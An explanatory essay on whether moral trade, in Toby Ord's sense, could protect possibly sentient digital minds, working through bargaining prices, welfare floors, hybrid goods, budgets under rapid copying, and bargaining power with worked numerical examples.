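# Moral trade as a source of protection for created minds

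## What is moral trade, and how could it protect a created mind?

Moral trade is trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views, whereas most trade rests on differences in taste, need or resources. When one person cares a great deal, on moral grounds, about something that another would hardly mind giving up, the first can offer the second something in exchange. Writers on the long-term future have begun to ask whether such trades could protect minds that nobody has created yet, chiefly digital minds running on computers whose owners see no reason to treat those minds well.

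In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord explained the idea with a story about two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities that help the world's poorest people. He likes plenty of vegetarian food but usually eats meat because it is slightly less trouble. He is a contractualist (roughly, someone who thinks morality rests on what people could agree to among themselves) and believes that animals do not matter morally. The friends agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty and Paul will give up meat. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and they check in with each other about it once a year.

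Both gain from this trade by their own standards. Paul would not have changed his diet for the animals' sake, but because he did, several hundred dollars a year now go to the poor. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to charities for the poor and would not have given 1 percent of her income for that cause alone. For this modest extra cost, she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. The trade works even though neither has persuaded the other of anything and Paul still thinks that animals do not matter.

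Ord calls a moral trade *pure* when both parties view the result as morally better, and *mixed* in all other cases. Victoria and Paul's deal is pure, although each also makes a small personal sacrifice. Even opponents can make a pure trade. In Ord's second story, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity, until an onlooker points out that the two gifts will largely cancel out. They send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which they both support. In a mixed trade, Victoria could pay a stranger who is undecided about vegetarianism to stop eating meat. She would get what she sees as a better world, and he would get the money. Ord's definition covers both forms but excludes exchanges that don't depend on the parties' moral differences. For example, two charities with different moral views might swap a car for a website redesign because they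 have different needs.

Every such trade has a *default*, which is what would happen if the parties made no deal. Each party compares an offer with the default and, if free to refuse, rejects anything worse. This leaves a range of possible terms for the two sides to bargain over.

Moral trade fits within existing economics because, as Ord notes, economists already count a person's moral preferences among her preferences. People rarely trade on these preferences, and vote swapping is one of the few established cases. Around the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair matched voters in different states. In 2000, for example, someone in a safe state who preferred Al Gore could vote for Ralph Nader in exchange for a Nader supporter in a swing state voting for Gore. Each thought the two votes did more good this way.

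### Minds that somebody makes

A *created mind* is a mind that someone deliberately brings into existence and that may be able to suffer. The usual example is a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider machine minds that are conscious, have desires, and can reason and decide for themselves, and argue that the interests of such minds could matter in their own right. Other created minds might be much simpler. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, start from a proposal to give every person their own simulated universe. Hardly anyone would stay happy for long in an empty universe, so the simulation would need other characters, like the computer-controlled characters in a video game, and some of these might be sentient.

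Ziesche and Yampolskiy grant that sentient digital minds are speculation, and that a character made of a few if-then rules probably feels nothing. For more complex characters, it is hard to see what would settle the question. Behaviour is a poor guide, since a program that feels nothing could still plead for mercy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the future, points out that people could also design digital minds never to complain, and even to enjoy a servitude that might still be bad for them. Ziesche and Yampolskiy would rather look for computational signs of suffering inside the program, where everything can be measured. But such measurements only help if we know which internal states hurt. In *Digital Suffering*, Saad (2023) presents Access Monitor Prevent, a strategy he and Adam Bradley devised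 for this problem, which starts by learning what a digital mind experiences and only then tries to prevent its suffering.

The makers of a digital mind could control its life far more completely than a farmer controls a hen's. They could copy it, or delete it and immediately replace it with the newest version. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that, given enough hardware, humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, so a mind might experience thousands of years in a single calendar year. The makers could also choose what the mind wants, even something as trivial as having someone press a particular red button at least once. They could choose what it can feel, too. Evolution set the strength of human pains and pleasures according to what helped our ancestors reproduce. Engineers don't have that limit, so Shulman and Bostrom allow that a digital mind's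 bliss and misery might both exceed anything humans have experienced.

*Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that some people will torture digital minds they own unless something prevents them. People can already torture animals in secret, but an animal's nervous system limits how much it can suffer, and its lifespan limits how long. Someone with a digital mind on a private computer might be able to raise both limits. The post offers little evidence for its prediction beyond online comments from people who say they enjoy putting AI-generated characters through gory or distressing scenes. But with enough computers in private hands, even a rare taste for cruelty could produce a great many victims.

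Sadism is only one cause of suffering. Ziesche and Yampolskiy distinguish harm that the human user intends, harm that the user causes unknowingly because the character's mind is so alien, and suffering that the user has no part in. A character might experience time at a different rate from its user and be bored for what feels like years, or characters might hurt one another. A promise not to be cruel would address only the intended harm.

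### Communities that set their own rules

The proposal applies to a world of many self-governing communities with different values, where no higher authority has both the power and the will to set standards for how created minds are treated. If one government ruled everywhere and cared about created minds, it could protect them by law, and there would be little need for trade.

Robert Nozick gave a well-known model of such a world in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any single pattern of society to be ideal for all of them. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes his alternative as a framework for a "community of communities", which protects everyone's rights and lets people join whatever voluntary associations they like. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, calls it a meta-utopia. One group within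 it might live by strict religious rules while another has no religious rules at all.

Nozick's framework protects people largely by letting them choose where to belong. That freedom attracts members, but it leaves the minds they create exposed. A created mind comes into existence inside a community it didn't choose, on hardware the community owns, and nobody has to let it leave unless the framework already recognises it as someone with rights.

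A *host community* is a self-governing group that creates or runs such minds and that others could pay to treat them better. The host communities that matter most here give these minds' welfare no weight, though they need not be cruel. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a robotics company that uses a training algorithm because it works extremely well, but the algorithm also causes the robots conscious suffering. Forethought likewise expects that self-interested people might create digital servants with bad lives if they benefited from it. In both cases the suffering is a by-product, so the community might accept a small payment to switch to another method that worked nearly as well. Payment would be much less likely to persuade a community that wanted the suffering for its own sake.

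### The people who would pay

The other side of the trade is the *concerned party*, a person or group willing to give something up so that created minds are spared. Anyone who thinks these minds matter could take this role, but people with a *suffering-focused view* are the most likely to give up a lot. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses that label for any moral view that gives primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, and adds that most such views leave room for other values.

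One of its arguments is a thought experiment about two planets, one empty and the other home to 1,000 miserable beings. A traveller could either create 1,000,000 happy beings on the empty planet or give the 1,000 miserable ones the means to live happily. Many people feel that the traveller should help the miserable beings, even though the other choice would produce a thousand times as many happy ones. But most would find it obviously right to give up the happiness of 1,000 existing beings to prevent a million miserable ones from coming into existence. So the presence of a miserable being seems to be a serious problem in a way that the absence of a happy one is not.

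The thought experiment shows why someone who believes that suffering outweighs happiness might care what happens on another community's computers. She would see limited value in using a large fortune, or a galaxy, to create happy people, but might see great value in using part of it to stop misery elsewhere. The experiment doesn't prove her view, since a reader might conclude only that those who already exist have the first claim on our help. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore gives other arguments too, including that for many people no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture.

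### The proposal

A host community creates minds and, by default, treats them however suits its purposes. A concerned party offers it something it wants, perhaps money, territory or help with a project, in return for keeping every mind of an agreed class above a *welfare floor*, a minimum standard of treatment. The floor might rule out a painful training method or limit how long a mind may run in distress. The host community accepts if it values the offer more than the freedom it loses, and the concerned party makes the offer if it values preventing the suffering more than what it gives up. Such a trade would usually be mixed, with moral gain on one side and ordinary gain on the other, but it would be pure if the concerned party gave to a cause the host community held sacred.

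The concessions needed to protect created minds may be small. Forethought argues that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, a minority who do care could bargain for large improvements, so long as the majority gives up little. One of Tomasik's examples suggests how this might happen. He imagines nature lovers who want to preserve wild ecosystems, suffering included, and supposes that some of them might be content with a virtual wilderness that skipped the suffering computations in the animals' brains. They would keep nearly everything they valued. A host community attached to its simulated wars or history might accept a similar change if it valued them as spectacle.

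The created mind is not a party to the trade. It offers nothing and may never hear of the deal. Like the animals that Paul no longer eats, it benefits only through what someone else offers on its behalf. Ord notes that moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of those who make the exchange, so whether the created mind is better off depends on whether the concerned party understands what is good for it. For example, a minimum standard that forbids causing pain would not help a mind that suffers only from boredom.

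Still, a mind with no power has few other ways to influence a negotiation. Shulman and Bostrom discuss theories that weigh each party's interests by its bargaining power. They object that these theories come close to "might makes right" and give no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of how much power the vulnerable have. Moral trade lets a powerful party use some of its bargaining power on behalf of such a mind, though the imbalance of power remains.

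A right would protect the mind even if no one offered anything in return, and the host community would owe good treatment to the mind itself. Under a moral trade, the community may refuse a buyer's offer. If it accepts, it owes the good treatment to the buyer, on whatever terms the buyer could negotiate.

The idea is recent. Tomasik's 2013 essay already contained a case about created minds, but its robot welfarists paid nobody. They fought the company in the legislature until the two sides agreed to a compromise that let the company use the painful algorithm only where it had shown an ethics committee a clear need. Ord's 2015 paper supplied the definition of moral trade and the option of paying, with animals rather than digital minds as its example. Forethought's 2025 essay brought created minds and moral trade together in its remark about a minority bargaining for digital welfare. A second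 Forethought essay, *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), discusses how many people might jointly pay for things that each of them values a little for moral reasons. It opens with a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy and who, without an agreement, will all fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves.

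## How would paying a community to spare a mind work?

A host community that treats its minds better than it would by default gives something up, perhaps computing speed or the accuracy of a simulation. The smallest payment that would make up for this loss is the community's *reservation price*. The concerned party's reservation price is the most it would pay to see the harm stop. If that is higher than the community's, any price between the two leaves both sides better off than the default. The gap between the two is the *surplus*, and the price they agree on determines how they share it.

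Suppose a community runs 1,000 simulated minds and subjects each of them to two harms. Harm A comes from careless programming, and removing it would take 2 units of resources (money, energy or computing time) per mind per year. Harm B comes from the process that makes the simulation useful, and removing it would take 50. The concerned parties would together offer up to 10 units per mind per year to remove either harm.

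For harm A, any price between 2 and 10 benefits both sides. At a price of 6, the concerned parties pay 6,000 units a year for something worth 10,000 to them, and the community receives 6,000 for a change that costs it 2,000. Each side gains 4,000. Another price in that range would divide the surplus of 8,000 differently but wouldn't change its size. Harm B stays because removing it would cost the community 50,000 units a year, and the concerned parties would pay 10,000 at most.

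How badly the minds suffer affects this result only through how much the buyers are willing to pay. Suppose harm B turns out to be much worse than harm A, and the buyers raise their limit for ending it to 40. That is four times what they would pay to end harm A, but the community would still refuse. Trade can therefore end the harm that is cheaper to remove and leave the worse one in place.

### Settling on a price

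The price for harm A need not be 6. A well-known solution to such bargaining problems, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If the price is *p*, the community gains *p* − 2 per mind and the concerned parties gain 10 − *p*. The product (*p* − 2)(10 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 6. But other prices could hold. Tomasik points out that in bargains of this kind, once one side has fixed its demand, the other does best to accept what is left, because taking less would leave it worse off and asking for more would ruin the deal. If the community will not go below 9, the concerned parties still do better by paying 9 than by walking away.

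Bargaining can also fail when both sides stand to gain. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) models a buyer and a seller who simultaneously choose their prices and the thresholds at which they will accept. Even in a version with complete information, where trade always produces a surplus, two purely self-interested parties can fail to reach a deal. This result is about trade in general, but it could also apply to created minds. Suppose the community insists on 12 units for removing harm A and the concerned parties offer 1. Neither side gains by giving way alone, because 12 is more than the change is worth to the buyers and 1 is less than it costs the community.

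In the same model, two parties always manage at least some trade when each chooses the terms that would work best if both chose them. The paper concedes that such thoroughly principled agents may seem far-fetched, and a host community that cares nothing for its minds is unlikely to be one. A more ordinary remedy is to talk, since the failure arises because both sides commit at once, and real negotiators can usually make a second offer.

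The surplus also has to cover the cost of arranging a deal and checking that the community keeps to it. If checking costs the concerned parties 3 units per mind per year, the most they can pay to have harm A removed falls from 10 to 7. If it costs 9, they can offer only 1, which is too little for a deal. Forethought expects these costs to be very small compared with the gains in a world with superintelligent AI, because people could send out enormous numbers of AI delegates to look for deals that benefit everyone involved.

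### Ord's diagram

Ord pictures moral trade on a graph where each point is something the two parties could do, separately or together. A point's height shows how good that option is on the first party's moral view, and its distance to the right shows how good it is on the second party's. The points cluster around a rising diagonal if the two views mostly agree, and slope downwards if they clash, because what is good on one view then tends to be bad on the other.

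An option is *Pareto optimal* if no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. Four of the options in Ord's drawing are Pareto optimal. A neutral onlooker would hope that the parties chose one of these four, since any other choice could be improved on one view without being made worse on the other.

Ord then marks the default. Two of the four Pareto optimal options are worse than the default for one of the parties, who would refuse them. The acceptable options all lie above and to the right of the default. An option's distance above the default is the first party's "moral surplus", and its distance to the right is the second party's. Ord warns that the parties could lose a considerable part of this surplus through poor negotiation, even if they reach a deal.

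The worked example fits on the same graph with one change. Ord's axes measure moral value, but the host community has no moral stake in how its minds fare, so its axis has to measure whatever it wants. The vertical axis is for the concerned parties and the horizontal one is for the community, with the default at zero. Removing harm A for free would move the point 10,000 units up and 2,000 to the left, so the community would refuse. Adding a payment of 6,000 moves the point 6,000 down and 6,000 to the right, which leaves each side 4,000 better off than at the default. Removing harm B for free would move the point 10,000 up and 50,000 to the left. A payment of 50,000 would bring the community back to its default but leave the concerned parties 40,000 below theirs.

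Ord introduces side payments with a case where no option seems acceptable to both people. By default, they will spend Sunday afternoon on separate projects reflecting their different moral views. They would achieve far more by working on one project together, but each thinks the other's project is so much less valuable that joining it would be slightly worse than working alone. They can take turns if the same choice comes up every week, but if it comes up only once, one of them can join the other's project in return for a payment. To keep the trade purely moral, the payer in Ord's example redirects some of the year's donations to a charity the other person chooses.

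They could also flip a coin and both work on the winner's project. Both may prefer an even chance of getting a helper on their favored project to working alone. If an even chance doesn't suit both, unequal odds might. In Ord's drawing, side payments give both parties more than a lottery can, and he expects this to hold unless the value of a payment changes quite unevenly with its size.

Lotteries would be more useful where the payment can't be divided. Suppose the concerned parties in the worked example can offer only the year's single launch slot to a distant star, which is worth 30,000 units to them and 25,000 to the community. They would lose three times as much by giving it up as they would gain from the removal of harm A. But if they gave the community a 20 percent chance of winning the slot, they would lose only 6,000 units on average, and the community would gain 5,000 on average,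 which is more than the 2,000 it needs. Both sides would therefore gain from the lottery, as long as neither minds gambling.

### Why the first concessions are cheap

How much a payment can achieve depends on how many harms are like harm A. Tomasik gives a reason to expect some. He imagines the nature lovers of his virtual-wilderness example, whom he calls deep ecologists, racing animal welfarists to control the first artificial general intelligence. The welfarists want to drastically reduce suffering in the wild, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Whoever wins will be able to impose their values on the whole future.

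The welfarists and the ecologists each have an even chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat 0, fighting is worth 50 on average to both. Tomasik suggests a compromise in which the welfarists remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. The welfarists would also keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and painless simulations. The ecologists might find this about 60 percent as good as total victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

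Both sides can do better by compromising than by fighting because the welfarists can choose which suffering to remove. Tomasik draws this as a graph with one side's score on each axis. A straight line between the two points where one side wins completely shows what each side can expect from fighting, depending on its chance of winning. The best available compromises form a concave curve, which bulges above this line. In his illustrative formula, the ecologists' score is 100 − *W*²/100, where *W* is the welfarists' score. Raising the welfarists' score from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' score by only 1 point. Raising it from 90 to 100 lowers the ecologists' score by 19, because by then only the animals the ecologists value most are left. On this curve, both sides could score almost 62.

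Both sides can gain from a compromise even when the odds are uneven. If the ecologists had an 80 percent chance of winning, fighting would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Nash's rule would give the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists would still end up with much less, but they would gain more from the compromise, about 14 points compared with 8.

The numbers are made up, but the reasoning applies to a host community that wants several things from its simulations, some much more than others. A community attached to its simulated history might insist on keeping the famous battles but care little about a minor character's toothache. Ending the toothache would then be one of the first concessions it made, and it would want little in return.

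Some goals work differently. Tomasik describes an agent who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of the available matter would give this agent only a quarter of the possible value, so it would prefer an even chance at all of it to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare. A host community with this kind of goal would lose more value from its first concession than from later ones of the same size, since giving up the first 1 percent of its matter would lose it about 2 percent of the value.

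Tomasik's other case, the compromise over the robotics company's painful training algorithm, shows how the parties might find concessions that require little sacrifice. The ethics committee separates the uses the company clearly needs from those it can do without. Tomasik expects this to reduce the number of suffering robots substantially while leaving the company free to use the algorithm where it matters most. He compares the dispute to current disputes about animal testing, and adds that a similar compromise could apply to psychological experiments on conscious artificial minds.

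A committee like this could save some of the 1,000 minds even from harm B. Suppose the cost of 50 units is an average, and removing the harm would cost 5 units for each of 400 minds and 80 for each of the other 600. The community would still reject a deal that covered all of them, but the concerned parties could buy relief for the 400 at any price between 5 and 10 units per mind. Someone outside the community should ideally sort the minds, because the community would have an incentive to claim that they were all in the expensive group.

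The terms of a deal can vary in kind as well as in number. *The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests that research on some types of digital creatures should follow something like the "Three Rs" that guide medical experiments on animals. These are replacement (using methods that avoid animals where possible), reduction (using fewer animals to get comparable information), and refinement (limiting the pain and distress of the animals used). A concerned party could try to buy any of these from a host community, probably at different prices. For example, a community that can't do without its simulated minds might readily agree to run half as many. The paper cautions that digital minds may differ from animal minds in many ways, so what is appropriate for one may not suit the other.

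In both of Tomasik's cases, the people who care about suffering gain concessions partly because they might otherwise win, in a race or in a legislature. A concerned party that can only pay has a weaker bargaining position, since the host community loses only the payment by ignoring it. But Tomasik also describes a trade that relies on payment. Many groups in the future might want to run computations that contain "suffering subroutines", smaller processes that suffer while doing part of a larger job. He compares these to pollution. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours can often reach a solution by bargaining, and Tomasik suggests that people who want to prevent suffering could do the same. They would give up stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled, and the other groups would switch to algorithms that don't suffer, even if these needed slightly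 more resources.

The deal works only if the community has just a slight preference against sparing the mind. Forethought's claim that a minority could considerably raise the welfare of digital beings rests on a similar condition, that the majority has to give up little enough for the improvement. The essay illustrates this with a multi-millionaire who longs to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, yet he might acquire most of the coins, because he wants them intensely and most of their owners would rather have his money. He will not get them all, because museums will keep some and some private owners are too attached to theirs to sell.

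Created minds could fare like the coins. People who care intensely about suffering might buy relief for most of the minds whose owners are indifferent, but fail where the owners are attached to what causes the suffering. The collector knows roughly what a coin costs, but nobody yet knows how much less useful a digital mind would be without the capacity to suffer, or whether its makers could remove that capacity without changing what the mind can do. If pain turned out to be essential to how such minds learn, far more of their suffering would resemble harm B.

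### Goods that serve two sets of values

The most efficient way to satisfy both sides is to find a single use of resources that each values highly. Forethought calls this a *hybrid good*. In its example, hedonists care only about bliss, and another group cares mainly about wisdom. If they divided their resources, one group would create blissful beings and the other wise ones. But they might agree to create a shared society of beings who are very blissful and very wise, and each group might then get nearly as much of what it values as if it had controlled all the resources. In the case of created minds, a painless simulation that still gave a host community what it wanted would be a hybrid good.

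Two parties can gain only so much in this way if both have *linear preferences*, meaning that each further unit of resources is worth as much to them as the last. Forethought's essay on moral public goods gives the example of two people who each control a galaxy, one of whom cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. Without a trade, each gets the full value of their own galaxy and, in the simplest case, nothing of value from the other. If they find a way of life that is almost perfect by both standards and adopt it in both galaxies, each gets nearly twice as much value as before. Neither can get more than twice as much, because there are only two galaxies.

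Most hybrids would fall well short of this. If the best available one achieved 75 percent of the possible value on each view, both parties would end up with 50 percent more value than if they kept their galaxies to themselves. If it achieved less than 50 percent, they would be better off not trading. A hundredfold gain would require at least a hundred parties and a hybrid that was nearly ideal for all of them, and Forethought doubts that one would exist in most cases. In an earlier essay, Forethought argues that even two parties with linear preferences are unlikely to gain much from a compromise if the best use of resources on each view is something very specific.

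Swapping resources has the same limit. Tomasik imagines one faction that needs planets rich in iron and carbon to make paperclips, and another that needs the energy of stars to simulate happy minds. If each begins with half of the planets and half of the stars, a swap can at most double what each can use. Tomasik also notes that compromise gains two factions nothing if they want the same resources for incompatible purposes and neither minds risk. For example, a faction that wants only staples would be as happy with a one-third chance of controlling everything as with a guaranteed third.

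A hybrid good changes this and can also shift bargaining power. Suppose someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips inside it. The staple faction wouldn't add the paperclips for its own sake, but in Tomasik's story it can now offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources. A host community could be in a similar position. If it can make its simulations painless while giving up almost nothing, it can offer this in trade to anyone who cares about suffering.

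The doubling limit matters less to a concerned party than it might seem, partly because it applies only to parties with equal resources. A group with one hundredth of the resources could in principle gain a hundredfold from a perfect hybrid, because its values would be realised everywhere. Its partner would gain only about 1 percent and would probably want a payment as well.

Second, the calculation assumes that each party sees the other's galaxy as worth nothing by default. To someone with a suffering-focused view, a galaxy full of suffering minds is worth far less than nothing. Suppose she gets 1 unit of value from her own galaxy and the suffering in the other counts as −5. In Forethought's example, she could gain at most 1 more unit. But she would gain 5 if the other galaxy's owners stopped causing suffering, even if they created nothing she valued.

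How much she would have to give the owners depends on how good the painless alternative is. If they have linear preferences, and painless methods give them 99 percent as much of what they want from the same resources, about a hundredth of a galaxy would make up for their loss. If painless methods give them only 60 percent as much, and they have to use those methods on the new territory too, she would have to give them two-thirds of a galaxy.

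## How much protection could concerned parties afford?

Even when a trade would benefit both sides, the concerned parties may not have enough money to cover every mind. In the worked example, the host community would remove harm A for any price above 2 units per mind per year, and the concerned parties would pay up to 10. If the two sides settle on 4 and the concerned parties have 5,000 units a year to spend, they can cover all 1,000 minds for 4,000 and have 1,000 left.

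Now suppose the community's population doubles to 2,000 for reasons unrelated to the trade. Covering everyone would cost 8,000. The concerned parties can protect 1,250 minds, and the other 750 still suffer harm A, even though the concerned parties value each one's relief at more than twice the price. The number of minds protected is the budget divided by the price, up to the size of the population.

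When the budget is limited, the negotiated price determines how many minds the buyers can protect. A budget of 5,000 protects 2,500 minds at a price of 2 per mind, but only 833 at 6 and 500 at 10. The cost of checking comes out of the same budget. If checking adds 3 per mind to a price of 4, the buyers can protect only 714.

### When minds are cheap to copy

A human population takes decades to double. Digital minds could multiply much faster, because people can copy software quickly and exactly whenever they have the hardware to run it. Shulman and Bostrom expect people to keep building that hardware for as long as its output pays for its manufacture. Growth that would take humans several centuries might then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. If the 1,000 minds doubled every year while the buyers' budget grew by 5 percent a year, there would be 32,000 minds after five years, and the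 buyers could protect about 1,600 of them.

Shulman and Bostrom note that if fast-multiplying digital minds had as strong a claim to a basic income as humans, a government could soon run out of money. So could a concerned party that paid a host community for each mind the community spared.

They also suggest that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit how many each person could make, perhaps by requiring parents to put down a bond large enough to meet a child's needs or by issuing a fixed number of permits. A concerned party could try to buy similar terms from a host community, such as a cap on the number of minds. It could also offer a flat 5,000 units a year to cover every mind, however many there were. Since removing harm A costs the community 2 units per mind, the community would gain from this deal until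 it had 2,500 minds. Beyond that, it would lose money and want to renegotiate.

Copying can also make protection cheaper per mind. If engineers could fix the careless programming behind harm A once, for 2,000 units, the fix would cost 2 units per mind for 1,000 minds and 0.2 for 10,000. But if the painless version ran more slowly, the community would bear the cost of the slowdown for every copy.

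It is also unclear what a buyer should pay for. *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, an essay on how such minds would differ from humans, raises the question of how the law would have to change to deal with minds that run about 10 million times faster than a human brain. Pricing a contract per calendar year raises the same problem. If a mind running 1,000 times faster than its neighbour also cost 4 units to protect, a buyer with a limited budget should protect it first, because without protection it would experience far more time in pain. The community might prefer to charge by how much computing power each mind used.

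### What a richer community would ask

A payment that tempts a poor community may not interest a rich one. Forethought's general point about timing applies here. While people are poor, a modest payment buys things they badly want. Once they are very rich, they already have those things, and a modest payment may do little to satisfy the wants that remain.

A formula in Forethought's essay on moral public goods shows how far the price might rise. It describes someone who wants ordinary comforts and simulations of herself. The value of her comforts is the square root of the number of dollars she spends on them, while each dollar spent on simulations adds 0.025, however many she already has. Suppose she runs some minds, and treating them better would lower her total value by 0.1. If she has only $4, a payment of 41 cents makes up for the loss, since the square root of 4.41 is 2.1. Once she has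 spent $400 on comforts, each further dollar adds more value if she spends it on simulations, so she needs $4 to make up for the same loss.

On this formula, the price rises about tenfold and then stays at $4 however rich she becomes. If none of her uses for money kept their value in this way, the price would keep rising, but only for losses that money can't directly replace, such as giving up a spectacle she enjoys or having to change her habits. If sparing the minds took 2 units of her computing power, 2 units would compensate her whether she was rich or poor.

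Concerned parties might therefore do well to sign long contracts while host communities are still poor.

### Bargaining power

Tomasik argues that compromises between groups with different values are unavoidably weighted by power. Each side can expect roughly what it would have won on average by fighting on. Its chance of winning depends on its money, political and cultural influence, technology and potential for growth. A person may care equally about every creature, but the compromise will reflect her values only as far as her power allows.

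Tomasik imagines a farmer, Joe, who believes that African Americans should be slaves and doesn't want his mind changed. A compromise weighted by power would leave society more than 99 percent against slavery, because Joe's side has almost no chance of winning. Tomasik suggests that Joe might accept a couple of extra shirts in return for letting the other side persuade him. The outcome seems right because Joe is wrong about slavery, but the same rule would apply if he were right. If hardly anyone in the future cared about created minds, those who did would have as little bargaining power as Joe.

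A weak group with potential to grow can lose by settling early. Tomasik compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell. A start-up can also lose by refusing, as Groupon did when it turned down $5.75 billion from Google and was worth less than that by 2012. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could still grow a great deal, so he wouldn't want it to compromise early for small concessions. Similarly, it makes sense for concerned parties to wait if they expect their influence to grow faster than what they would have to give up for protection, and to trade early otherwise.

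Concerned parties can also trade their influence for protection. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argued that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering, but suggested that people who want to reduce suffering should let others pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards. Their agreement not to oppose colonisation is worth something to the other side only if they could have delayed or obstructed it.

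People with a suffering-focused view may also be able to give up more than others with the same wealth. Tomasik points out that negative utilitarians (roughly, people who think only the reduction of suffering matters) don't need vast resources of their own, because they aren't trying to fill the universe with anything.

Forethought makes a rough guess at the share altruists might have in such bargains. It focuses on people with roughly linear preferences, who will still want more galaxies after everyone else has enough. If 1 in *N* people is altruistic when the bargaining takes place, Forethought guesses that about 10 in *N* people with linear preferences will be altruists. For example, if 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic, about 1 percent of this group would be.

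The guess gives altruists a larger share than they have of the population because few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But other people could come to have linear preferences too, perhaps by reasoning their way to them with help from superintelligent advisers. People who become very wealthy might also end up pursuing whichever of their desires is hardest to satisfy, which could be a selfish one. For example, someone might value 2,000 identical blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000.

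Forethought doesn't derive the figure of 10 from data, and many of these altruists might not be concerned parties. Some would rather create happy people in their own galaxies than pay to spare minds in someone else's. The share held by people willing to pay to protect created minds could therefore be well below 10 in *N*.

Still, even 1 percent might be enough. Suppose the concerned parties own one of 100 galaxies. If painless methods are 99 percent as good, as in the earlier example, owners with linear preferences would each need only about a hundredth of a galaxy to switch, so one galaxy would just cover the other 99. But if painless methods are only 90 percent as good, each owner would need a ninth of a galaxy, and the same galaxy would cover only nine of them. A modest improvement in painless methods could therefore protect created minds as much as a large increase in the number of people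 who care about them.

### How spending responds to price

The budget of 5,000 may change with the price. Suppose a buyer has 25,000 units a year to divide between sparing created minds and everything else she wants. How much she spends on the minds at a given price depends on how she trades off the two.

If a concerned party's preferences are linear, she might value sparing each mind as much as spending 10 units on other things, no matter how many minds she has already spared. She would then spend everything on sparing minds if the price per mind is below 10 units, and nothing if it is above 10.

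If her preferences are diminishing, each further mind she spares matters less to her than the last, and so does each further unit she spends on other things. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of the minds she spares is the square root of their number, and the value of her other spending is the square root of its amount. At a price of *p*, she does best by spending 25,000/(1 + *p*) on the minds.

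Finally, she might spend a fixed share of her resources on the minds, whatever the price. If the share is one-fifth, she always spends 5,000.

| Preferences | Price of 12 | Price of 4 | Price of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | spends 0, spares 0 | spends 25,000, spares 6,250 | spends 25,000, spares 12,500 |
| Diminishing | spends 1,923, spares 160 | spends 5,000, spares 1,250 | spends 8,333, spares 4,167 |
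| Fixed share | spends 5,000, spares 417 | spends 5,000, spares 1,250 | spends 5,000, spares 2,500 |

The table assumes that there are enough minds to spare. If someone invents a cheaper painless method and the price falls from 4 to 2, the fixed-share buyer spares twice as many minds but spends no more. The buyer with diminishing preferences spends more and spares over three times as many. The linear buyer was already spending all she had, so she also spares twice as many, but she would have spent nothing at a price of 12. The middle row depends on how quickly value levels off. If value grew with the logarithm of the amount, which levels off faster than the square root, this buyer would also spend a fixed share.

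Forethought thinks that fixed shares come closest to how people behave today. When people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, they rarely respond by giving a larger share of their income. One explanation is that a person behaves as if a selfish part of her and a moral part had agreed to split her resources. If concerned parties behave like this, research into painless methods would help created minds only by letting the same amount of money protect more of them. If many buyers pooled their money, each would pay only a small part of the cost of sparing a mind, but they still wouldn't give more, and each might be tempted to let the others pay.

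Greater wealth might make people more generous even where lower prices don't. Selfish wants often run out sooner than moral ones, so someone a million times richer than today's rich might have little left that she wants to buy for herself. Forethought accepts that this could raise the share of resources people spend on altruistic ends, but doubts that it would raise it to a majority. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 percent. They give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or roughly 6 percent of that income. Future technology could also give the rich new selfish things to buy, such as galaxies to collect or galaxy-sized artworks to build in competition with their rivals.

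These figures describe giving in general. A person who thinks torture on another community's computers is the worst thing in the universe may behave quite differently from the average billionaire. But if most of the money has to come from people who care only mildly, today's giving habits are a reason to expect small budgets.

### Would the concerned parties stay rich?

Competition could gradually shrink the resources that concerned parties have for protection. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on what spacefaring civilisations might value, starts from the premise that those who value expansion more will expand more. If so, groups that value expansion less will end up with a smaller share of the universe. The essay leaves open how strong this effect is.

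Concern for suffering might be a particular handicap. If two groups both want to fill space with happy people, but only the first minds causing suffering along the way, the first has to check whether its machines suffer and avoid painful methods even when they work best. Some of its members may doubt that it should expand at all. The second group can use the fastest method available, and after many rounds of expansion it would own most of the stars.

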